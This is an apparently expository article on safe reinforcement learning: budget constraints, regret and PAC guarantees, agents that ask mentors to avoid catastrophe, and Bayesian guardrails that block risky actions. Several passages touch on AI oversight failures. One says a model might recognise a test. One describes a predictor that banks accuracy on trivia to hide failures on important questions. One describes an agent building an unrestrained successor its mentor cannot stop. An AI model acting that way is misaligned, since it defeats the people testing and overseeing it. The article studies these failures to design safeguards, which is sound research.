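### A policy that spends twice its budget

McMahan and Zhu use a two-step problem to prove that the usual constraints are weak. Step one costs either B or nothing, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At step two the agent can stop, which costs and earns nothing, or go on, which costs B and earns a reward x.

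Under the expectation constraint, the agent may toss a fair coin at step two to decide whether to go on. Its expected cost is B/2 for step one plus B/2 for step two, which equals the budget B. But with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, step one costs B and the agent still goes on, so it spends 2B.

A better policy is to continue only if step one was free. This never costs more than B and has the same expected reward as the coin toss, x/2. Both policies have an expected cost of B, so the expectation constraint is no reason to prefer this one. Standard solvers choose the coin toss because they look for policies that ignore past costs, one of which is always optimal under an expectation constraint.

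The overshoot can be much larger. If step one costs 50B with probability 1 per cent and is otherwise free, its expected cost is still B/2. The coin toss still meets the budget in expectation, but the agent now spends 51B with probability 0.5 per cent. No policy could always stay within B here, because the agent can't avoid step one. But the same overshoot occurs if the agent can skip step one but earns enough by taking it.

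A chance constraint limits how often the agent overspends, but not by how much. Once the agent exceeds the budget, further spending in that episode doesn't affect whether the constraint is met. In McMahan and Zhu's version, step one has an arbitrarily large cost with probability δ and is otherwise free. The best policy under the chance constraint then always continues at step two, even after overspending.

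Setting a smaller budget does not solve the problem either. Under the expectation constraint, the budget has to fall to B/2 before the agent stops overspending, and then it can never go on at all. It earns nothing, when it could have earned x/2 safely, and x can be as large as one likes. For the original problem, where step one costs B half the time, the best policies compare as follows:

| Constraint | Choice at step two | Highest spending | Expected reward |
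| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation, budget B | Toss a fair coin | 2B, with probability 25% | x/2 |
| Expectation, budget B/2 | Always stop | B | 0 |
| Chance, budget B, δ = 10% | Go on if step one was free, and one time in five if it was not | 2B, with probability 10% | 0.6x |
| Anytime, budget B | Go on only if step one was free | B | x/2 |

With a chance constraint, lowering the limit can even make the agent do the opposite of what it should. Suppose step one costs B with probability δ and is otherwise free, and the designer lowers the limit to B/2. If step one was free, continuing would break the limit, so the agent stops and gives up a reward the original limit would have allowed. If step one cost B, the agent has already broken the limit, so it continues and spends 2B in total.

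### Remembering what has been spent

To satisfy the anytime constraint, the agent needs to remember its total cost so far, so McMahan and Zhu replace each state with a pair, the original state and that cost. For the car, "at the junction" becomes "at the junction, with 12 litres used".

The planner starts from the initial state with zero cost and works forwards. For each pair, it permits only actions whose highest possible cost would keep the total within B, and it adds every pair those actions could lead to. Because these restrictions enforce the budget, the planner can then solve the result as an ordinary Markov decision process with any standard method. The two-step problem has two pairs after step one, and in the pair with cost B the only permitted action is to stop.

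An action can be within the budget and still lead to a dead end, such as a village the car has enough fuel to reach but not to leave. The planner gives dead ends a value of minus infinity and works backwards from the last step, so earlier choices avoid them. McMahan and Zhu prove that this procedure finds the best policy that satisfies the anytime constraint, if one exists. They also prove that such a policy never needs to choose actions at random.

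Some language-model agents use only the first half of this method. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with limits on steps, tokens (the units of text a model processes) or calls to other software. The remaining budget appears in the text the agent reads, but overspending only lowers its reward in training, so the agent may still overspend. A hard stop is easy to add for these limits, because a program can cap how much the next call uses and refuse the call if too little of the budget is left. A hard stop is harder to add when the budget limits damage that nobody can predict before the agent acts.

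### The price in computation

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu show this by translating the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry, into this one. At step i the agent takes or leaves item i, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The bag's capacity is the budget. The problem is hard because the number of different totals the agent might have spent can double with every step. In their experiments, the exact method took about a minute with 15 steps.

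With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent adds the next number to one of two running totals, each with a budget of half the list's sum. It can stay within both budgets only by splitting the list into equal sums. Approximating the best policy to within any fixed distance is also NP-hard, because the algorithm would still have to find such a split.

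McMahan and Zhu get around this by allowing a small overspend, ε. Their algorithm rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, which greatly reduces the number of possible totals. Rounding understates each cost by at most ε/H, so the agent spends at most B + ε in total, and it earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within B. If costs are not too large, the running time is polynomial for any fixed number of budgets. With a permitted overspend of 10 per cent, the algorithm solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds.

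If the agent must never exceed B, the designer can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. The policy may then earn much less, because the best achievable reward can drop suddenly as the budget shrinks. For example, the agent can no longer take an action that costs exactly B.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) later removed the need to choose between overspending and this loss when there is a single budget. Its algorithm searches for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given reward, and it rounds rewards instead of costs. The resulting policy keeps strictly to B and earns within ε of the best possible reward. The running time is polynomial under mild conditions on the rewards, but the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps. The hardness results for two or more budgets still hold, and chance constraints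 are also provably hard to approximate.

### The finished policy and the learning process

All these constraints apply to the agent's final policy. They don't limit how much the agent overspends while it learns, so even an anytime constraint can be part of a guarantee that holds only at the end of training.

Common safe reinforcement learning methods and benchmarks also limit the cost of the final policy, usually only in expectation. Many methods subtract a penalty for each unit of cost from the reward, and increase the penalty when the estimated average cost exceeds the budget, so the agent often has to exceed the budget before the penalty is large enough to stop it. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and called the final policy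 safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. The most reliable method was safe in 96 per cent of the settings. A method that adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward, without forbidding any action, was safe in only 25 per cent.

For four of the methods, they also measured costs during training on the easiest level. In one task, a simulated humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than 100% on average. The fourth stayed within the budget throughout but barely learned to run. Exceeding the budget harms nobody in a simulator, but it could harm the users of a system that keeps learning after release.

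Researchers who measure violations during learning often let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. If an agent alternates between episodes one unit over the budget and episodes one unit under it, the usual measure adds up to zero. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) instead uses strong violation, which counts only the excess and in this example comes to K/2 after K episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety Margins* (2026) presents a method that keeps strong violation nearly constant as training continues, whereas the bound for an earlier method grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The learner can still exceed the budget in some episodes.

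The learner needs some initial knowledge to avoid all violations. If it knows the highest possible cost of every action and always has a free action, it can apply McMahan and Zhu's filter from the first episode and never exceed B. If it doesn't know the costs, it may have to take an action to discover that it is too expensive. McMahan and Zhu call learning without violations an important open question. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the existence of a safe policy does not protect a learner that doesn't know that policy.

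Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, therefore give the learner a cautious policy, which it can get from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the action and then follow the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over. The estimate includes a margin for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gathers data, so the agent gradually gains more freedom. They prove that

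P(expected cost of episode n ≤ d, for every n ≤ N) ≥ 1 − δ,

where N is the number of training episodes and later costs within an episode count for less. This is an anytime guarantee over the whole of training, but the quantity it bounds is an expected cost. A single episode may still cost far more than d.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, and its measured average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its cautious starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. These results support the method more than the theorem, because the experiments estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which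 is not guaranteed to be large enough. The theorem also requires a safe starting policy and known limits on how sharply the environment can respond to small changes. It assumes that the agent starts afresh after every episode, so it does not cover mistakes that a reset cannot undo.

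## Learners that cannot afford one fatal mistake

A surgical robot or a car on a public road gets no fresh start after a fatal mistake, unlike the agents that SOOPER trains. Most learning theory assumes that a learner can make up for any mistake later, because it measures success by regret, the learner's total shortfall against a comparison strategy. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average shortfall per step tends to zero. If regret is at most √T, the average shortfall over a million steps is at most 0.001, but the total may still be 1,000. If the worst mistake adds 1 to regret, the learner may therefore make a thousand such mistakes, and even more if it beats the comparison strategy on other steps.

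### Slack earned on trivia

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses this loophole in *Online guarantees and AI control*, a post on the website Arbital. He favors online guarantees, which ensure that on any sequence of data, the total quality of the predictions is close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class, such as all strategies a living human could carry out. The usual alternative covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data, and real data seldom keep the same distribution. Regret is the gap between the learner's total performance and that of the best strategy in the class. If each outcome reveals how every strategy would have done, regret can be as small as the logarithm of the number of strategies. If the learner must try a strategy to learn how good it is, regret is generally proportional to that number.

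Suppose a predictor makes 10,000 predictions, of which 9,900 concern a trivial detail. Humans guess the detail correctly half the time and the predictor 60 per cent of the time. Humans would get the other 100 predictions, which are important, all right, and the predictor gets them all wrong. The predictor is right 5,940 times and a human about 5,050 times, so its regret against humans is −890. It satisfies any bound on that regret despite getting every important prediction wrong. Christiano describes this as earning a point for each success on trivia and using one up on each important failure. He thinks a predictor would be very unlikely to behave this way naturally, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

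To fix this, he proposes comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself. The comparison class could include every strategy humans could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear predictor that uses its outputs as an extra input. In the example, a human who relied on the predictor for trivia and on their own judgment for the rest would be right 6,040 times, which gives the predictor a regret of 100. But √10,000 is also 100, so a regret bound of √T would still allow the predictor to fail on every important question. The fix helps only if important failures add up to more than the permitted regret.

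Christiano himself calls the repair "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He also considers online guarantees crude, because they describe actual performance poorly even for algorithms built to satisfy them. The guarantees also depend on feedback, so a predictor trained on questions with known answers has no guarantee on questions whose answers nobody can supply.

### Rare runs with enormous regret

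A bound on expected regret also does not show how much regret varies between runs. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies this variation in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each arm gives random rewards from its own unknown distribution. Each time the learner plays an inferior arm, regret grows by the difference between the best arm's mean reward and that arm's mean reward.

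Their theorem concerns reward distributions from a one-parameter exponential family, such as normal distributions with known variance. Let d(a, b) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions with means a and b, which measures how quickly data from the first rule out the second. Number the arms from best to worst, with means μ₁ > μ₂ > …, and let N_i(T) be the number of times the learner plays arm i in T steps. An algorithm is optimized if E[N_i(T)]/log T tends to 1/d(μ_i, μ₁) for every inferior arm in every environment of the family. This is the lowest rate that any consistently good algorithm can achieve. For every optimized algorithm, every environment, every i ≥ 2 and every γ between 0 and 1,

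lim inf_{T→∞} inf_x [log P(N_i(T) > x) / log x] ≥ −Σ_{j<i} inf_{z<μ_i} [d(z, μ_j)/d(z, μ_i)],

where x ranges from T^γ to (1 − γ)T and z over the possible means below μ_i. Suppose also that the infimum over z of d(z, a)/d(z, b), with z below b, equals 1 for every pair of possible means a > b. Then log P(N₂(T) > x)/log x tends to −1 uniformly over the same range of x, and for i ≥ 3 the right-hand side above equals −(i − 1).

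The chance that regret exceeds x is about 1/x, up to factors that vanish on a logarithmic scale. If two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means that differ by 1, a standard optimized algorithm typically has regret of about 2 ln T, or 28, over T = 1,000,000 steps. But the chance that its regret exceeds 100,000 is very roughly 1 in 100,000. Mean regret grows only as log T, while mean squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T or faster.

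Large regret most likely arises when the best arm gives unusually poor rewards early on and the algorithm then rarely plays it again. About log T unlucky rewards are enough, and the probability of getting that many shrinks only as a power of T. A bad arm would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to T to cause equally large regret, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in T.

The extra condition holds for normal rewards but not for rewards of 0 or 1, which give a somewhat lighter tail. With success rates of 60 and 50 per cent, for example, the exponent is −1.32 instead of −1. But Fan and Glynn also show that for any family, the exponent gets arbitrarily close to −1 if the two best arms are similar enough. They propose more exploration as a remedy. For a class of standard algorithms, exploring 1 + b times as much lowers the exponent to −(1 + b) or less, but raises typical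 regret. Extra exploration also gives some protection against wrong assumptions. Without it, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T if the best arm's rewards vary more than the designer assumed.

### Errors at every level of accuracy

Some guarantees limit the number of errors rather than their total size. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) compares the two kinds for an agent that learns over many episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Let Δ_k be the difference between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward of the policy in episode k. Regret R(T) is the sum of Δ_k over T episodes, and N_ε is the number of episodes with Δ_k > ε in an infinite run. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In the table, F is a bound that may also depend on S, A, H and log(1/δ).

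| Guarantee | In symbols | What it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret, for all T | P(R(T) > F(T) for some T) ≤ δ | The worst possible policy in infinitely many episodes |
| PAC | P(N_ε > F(1/ε)) ≤ δ, for one chosen ε | A shortfall of ε/2 in every episode |
| Uniform-PAC | P(N_ε > F(1/ε) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ | A finite number of errors of each size |

For a patient, one severe complication is very different from many mild side effects, but the two can add equally to a learner's regret. A PAC bound limits how many errors exceed ε but not by how much.

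Their first theorem is that no algorithm can achieve both a sublinear expected regret bound for all T and a finite PAC bound for small enough ε on all two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Sublinear expected regret requires the algorithm to keep trying both arms forever, in case the one that looks worse is really better. A finite PAC bound requires it to stop at some point. The second theorem has four parts:

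- A PAC bound of order 1/ε² gives a high-probability regret bound of order T^(2/3) at one particular T of order ε^(−3). In some decision process, an algorithm with this PAC bound has regret of at least order T^(2/3) for every T.
- For any ε, δ and PAC bound, some algorithm satisfies the bound in some decision process and has regret proportional to T.
- For any regret bound F(T) that tends to infinity, some algorithm satisfies it for all T, with probability 1 − δ, in some decision process, but makes infinitely many errors larger than ε for every sufficiently small ε.
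- For any such high-probability regret bound, some algorithm satisfies it in some decision process while its expected regret is proportional to T.

Uniform-PAC removes most of these gaps by moving "for some ε" inside the probability, just as an anytime guarantee does with time. The third theorem assumes that F is of order C₁/ε + C₂/ε², where C₁ and C₂ are positive and don't depend on ε. Then Δ_k tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ, and the PAC bound F holds for every ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂) for all T. Both orders ignore logarithmic factors.

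The fourth theorem gives an algorithm, UBEV, that achieves this. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε > 0 jointly, N_ε is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) × min(1 + εS²A, S) × polylog(A, S, H, 1/ε, 1/δ),

where polylog stands for a polynomial in logarithms. With the same probability, UBEV's policies converge to optimal ones and its regret is of order H²(√(SAT) + S³A²) polylog(S, A, H, T) for all T. UBEV uses confidence sequences, whose allowance for repeated looks grows only with ln ln n. Earlier algorithms used a margin that grows with log T, which makes them retry every action in every state forever, including the bad ones.

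Even so, Uniform-PAC can permit a very large number of errors. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, UBEV's bound allows 200,000 episodes that each lose more than half of the largest possible reward, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a learner that can make a fatal mistake needs a bound on the total probability of making one.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

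In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set out to bound the total risk of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and takes an action y_t. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps, even if the risks are not independent.

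Multiplying the chances of survival at each step shows how small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe at each of T steps is 1/√T, the average risk tends to zero as T grows, which would satisfy a sublinear regret bound. But with 10,000 steps, the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The agent can't learn these payoffs by trial and error, since it sees only whether it has survived. Instead, it may ask a mentor, who has a fixed policy π and shows what they would do with the current input. Regret compares the two chances of survival:

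R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t).

The aim is for the expected value of the total regret R_T to tend to zero as T grows, whatever the payoffs and the mentor's policy. This is much stronger than requiring R_T to be sublinear. The number of questions must also be sublinear in T, so that the share of steps on which the agent asks tends to zero.

To decide when to ask, the agent needs some link between old situations and new ones. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

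|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did at input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

### Why a mentor is not enough

These assumptions alone don't suffice. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm with a sublinear number of questions, worst-case expected regret tends to 1:

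lim_{T→∞} sup E[R_T] = 1,

where the supremum runs over payoff functions and mentor policies. In other words, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows L and every input in advance.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is riskiest at the midpoint. Which action is safe varies at random between sections, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and T, because the agent could ask about every section if there were too few, and if there were too many, each would be so narrow that local generalization would make the wrong action almost harmless.

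Suppose L = 1 and the agent asks T^(2/3) questions, which is 10,000 in a million steps. With 100,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least nine in ten, and in those it picks the wrong action half the time on average. Each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 400,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so the chance of catastrophe is about two in three. Over a billion steps, with the number of sections chosen in the same way, the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

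### When to ask

Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. They assume that the policy belongs to a class that the agent knows, and that the class satisfies one of two conditions. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension d, which is the number of mistakes that a worst-case opponent can force on the best possible learner. The second is a finite VC dimension d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every pattern of two actions. The second condition also requires inputs to be σ-smooth, meaning that the chance of the next input falling in any region is at most 1/σ times the region's share of the input space.

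The algorithm combines two rules. The first is a version of Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor for an answer and uses it to update the weights. The second rule compares each action Hedge proposes with the mentor's earlier answers. If the mentor has never taken that action at an input close enough to the current one, the agent asks for help.

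Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the cost of each. In n dimensions, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), but the cost of each shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the total shrinks. For two actions, the theorem is

E[R_T] = O((dL/σ) T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T),

E[questions] = O(T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) ((d/σ) log T + D^n)),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs and σ drops out under the Littlestone condition. The same bound holds for regret measured by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them.

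The rates depend heavily on the dimension. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the powers of T give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions in one dimension, and a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions in ten. The agent would need 10⁴² steps to reduce the regret term to 0.01 in ten dimensions.

A second algorithm, for one-dimensional inputs, has a bound with no hidden constants. It divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, and splits any interval that gets many visits. If the mentor's policy consists of at most K segments with one action each, and the first intervals have length 1/g, then

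R_T ≤ 2LKT/g²,

with at most (D + 4)g questions. Take a mentor who switches action at a single threshold between 0 and 1, so that K = 2, and let L = 1 and g = 20,000. Over a million steps, the agent adds at most 1 per cent to the mentor's risk of catastrophe and asks at most 100,000 questions. For a billion steps with the same added risk, about 3.2 million questions suffice, or 0.3 per cent of the steps.

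### A world with no way back

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world where its actions determine which states it reaches and some states have no exit. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can only guess which is which without help.

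Under many standard definitions of regret, an agent that chose Hell would count as a success. These definitions compare the agent with a reference policy in the states the agent reached, and in Hell all actions are equally bad. The 2025 definition compares the total rewards that the agent and the mentor get when each runs separately from the same starting point, so the agent that chose Hell has a regret of almost T.

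The proof links four learning problems by three reductions. The first turns a learner that sees the right action at every step into one that sees it only at random steps, k on average. The second turns that learner into one that avoids catastrophe by adding the distance check. The third shows that the same algorithm earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its expected regret in summed payoffs is at most R for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in reward is at most (T + 1)R. The argument uses the payoffs to represent chances of moving to particular states, so a small R means that the agent and the mentor are about equally likely to be in any given set of states at each step. At most one unit of reward per step depends on the difference.

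Under the same conditions on the policy class, the final theorem is

regret in reward = O(L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + s)),

questions = O(T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + s + E[Dⁿ])),

where s is 1/σ for smooth inputs and 0 under the Littlestone condition. Regret in reward is only sublinear, so this bound alone would permit a certain catastrophe near the end of the run, when little reward is left to lose. The separate bound on catastrophe still tends to zero, as T^(−1/(2n+2)) apart from logarithms.

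### Mentors, distances and policy classes

All these bounds compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor's small risks add up to a likely catastrophe over a long run, an agent with zero regret is just as likely to cause one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application. The mentor must also be available at every step to answer before the agent acts, which may be more practical for a supervised surgical robot than for a fast-moving car.

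*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and its expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Acting is beneficial at one familiar point, the origin. The paper proves that if the expected distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always acts at the first step has infinite expected regret. It also proves that if all inputs lie at distance T from the origin, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear expected regret, because there are no safe inputs to learn on.

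Their algorithm abstains beyond a distance of ln T from the origin. Within it, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and acts unless earlier results in the same cube show that acting is harmful. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, expected regret is

O((L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)),

where σ² now measures the noise in the rewards. This is sublinear but doesn't tend to zero. Over a million steps, the agent may explore at distances of up to about 14, where one action can lose almost 14L. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can absorb any of them. The method also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

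Local generalization is as essential as the mentor. Without it, the payoff could be 1 when the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise, so the first mistake would be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret then tends to 1 for any algorithm whose number of questions grows sublinearly, even if the inputs are uniform and the mentor only has to pick out a single interval. Local generalization is plausible for many inputs in a suitable encoding. In an example from the 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. The algorithm works without being given L or the encoding, but it needs exact distances to earlier inputs. The paper compares this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

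The assumption that the agent knows the policy class is also demanding, because the class must contain the mentor's exact policy. If the mentor is a human doctor, nobody could write down such a class. The algorithm also keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation to the class. With one-dimensional inputs, a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the bound on the size of this approximation is about 10⁵⁶ policies.

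### One horizon or every moment

The bound on catastrophe applies to the total by step T, a horizon the designer chooses in advance. Because catastrophe is irreversible, an agent that is safe at step T was also safe at every earlier step, so the bound limits the chance of a catastrophe at any moment up to T. This is an anytime guarantee over a finite horizon. Its δ is the mentor's own risk plus the agent's regret, so unlike a hard limit, it allows some chance of failure.

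The guarantee does not get stronger as an agent runs, and it ends after step T. Regret tends to zero only across agents designed for longer and longer horizons, because an agent designed for a longer horizon is more cautious from the start. In one dimension, an agent built for a thousand steps copies the answer from an earlier input up to 0.01 away, while one built for a million steps does so only up to 0.0001 away.

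Plaut and colleagues note that a standard doubling trick removes the need to know the horizon T. Whenever the horizon runs out, the agent restarts with one twice as long. But each restart adds its own regret, so the total no longer tends to zero. For the one-dimensional algorithm with a single threshold, L = 1 and g = T^(5/6), the bound for each run is 4T^(−2/3), which falls by 37 per cent with each doubling. If the first run lasts one step, the bounds add up to more than 10, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the first run lasts a million steps, they add up to only 0.11 per cent over an infinite future.

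If the first run is long enough, doubling gives an anytime guarantee with no final date, relative to a mentor who is equally safe forever. However, the learner must ask questions often early on, in up to half the steps of the first run under this bound. The designer needs to know L to calculate the 0.11 per cent, but the algorithm can run without it.

### A promise never to be first

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a guarantee that holds at every step, however long the agent runs. Their agent plans with a Bayesian prior that covers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is now a large penalty chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, trying something new can gain the agent little, and the agent believes it could lose a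 great deal. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

Let E be any event that a computer program can recognize from the history of the interaction, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

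L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent never triggers E until one of the mentors does. If the mentors never cause a catastrophe of this kind, neither does the agent. They also prove that, at all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's prospects are close to or better than those under the best mentor. That comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it would not register an earlier fall into Hell.

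Each additional bit in the description of the event doubles the required L, and the bound on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. If K(E) + C is 100, L must be about 10³⁰. The agent also avoids harmless novelty, including achievements beyond what its mentors can do. No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

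## A guardrail that bounds the risk of each action

An agent can rely on a mentor only while someone competent is available to answer. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a guardrail, a program that estimates the risk of each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if the risk may be too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that testing before release is not enough because tests are spot checks, and a clean result may mean only that the testers missed something or that the model recognized the test.

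Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the guardrail has to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the wrong estimates may outweigh the right one. If it adopts the most pessimistic estimate, it never underestimates the risk. When some theories fit the data much better than others, the guardrail should consider only the plausible ones, so it needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible.

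A theory τ gives a probability to everything the system might observe and a probability of harm to every action. The set of theories includes the true one, τ*. Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior. The guardrail picks a cautious theory and rejects the action if that theory's probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

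### A bound that holds eventually

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The posterior on the true theory then tends to 1. For each action, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some time N, the probability of harm under this theory is at least the true probability.

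In the proof, τ* has the highest posterior after enough data. The theory the guardrail picks has a product of posterior and probability of harm at least as large as that of τ*. Its posterior is no larger than that of τ*, so its probability of harm must be at least as large.

The bound does not apply before step N, so it allows any number of fatal actions until then. N depends on the data, the theorem puts no limit on it, and nobody can tell when it has passed without knowing which theory is true. On average, the logarithm of the odds in favour of τ* over a rival grows at each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so a rival that makes nearly the same predictions can remain more probable than τ* for a long time.

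### A bound that holds at every moment

A learning agent chooses its actions based on what it has seen, so its observations are not independent. As a result, the posterior on the true theory may never approach 1. But it is unlikely ever to fall far below the prior, which is enough for an anytime guarantee.

Let w_t(τ) be the posterior of theory τ after t observations, and let P_τ(z) be the probability it gives to z as the next one. By Bayes' rule,

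1/w_{t+1}(τ*) = Σ_τ w_t(τ) P_τ(z) / [w_t(τ*) P_τ*(z)].

To get the expected value under the true theory, multiply by P_τ*(z) and add over every z that τ* allows. The factor P_τ*(z) cancels, which leaves

E[1/w_{t+1}(τ*)] ≤ [1/w_t(τ*)] × Σ_τ w_t(τ) Σ_z P_τ(z) = 1/w_t(τ*),

because each theory's probabilities add up to 1 and so do the weights. The reciprocal of the posterior is therefore a supermartingale. Multiplied by the prior P(τ*), it starts at 1, and Ville's inequality gives

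P(w_t(τ*) ≤ δP(τ*) for some t) ≤ δ.

The true theory's prior divided by its posterior can be read as the wealth of a gambler who bets against that theory, with the weighted average of all the theories as her alternative.

The guardrail now ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α stays in. If α is below δP(τ*), the true theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, and so

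P(true risk of x ≤ highest risk of x under any plausible theory, for every t and x) ≥ 1 − δ.

The published proof of this last step considers a single time t. But it relies on the bound above, which covers the lowest value the posterior ever takes, so the result holds at all times at once. It also holds for all actions at once, so an agent can propose a thousand actions and take whichever one passes without weakening the guarantee, though the guarantee still bounds the risk of a single action.

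Bengio and colleagues also show that the bound on the posterior is essentially the best possible. In their example, a rival theory assigns probability 1 to a first observation that has probability δ under the true theory, and the two theories give the same probabilities for everything afterwards. The observation occurs with probability δ. If it does, and the prior on the true theory is small, the posterior on the true theory falls to about δ times the prior, and no later data can raise it again.

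### Three theories about a bridge

Suppose a robot has to carry a heavy load over a bridge that may be sound, worn or failing. It has crossed ten times with light loads, and the bridge creaked twice.

| Theory | Chance of a creak | Risk with a heavy load | Prior | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 55.1% |
| Worn | 30% | 2% | 30% | 39.9% |
| Failing | 50% | 10% | 20% | 5.0% |

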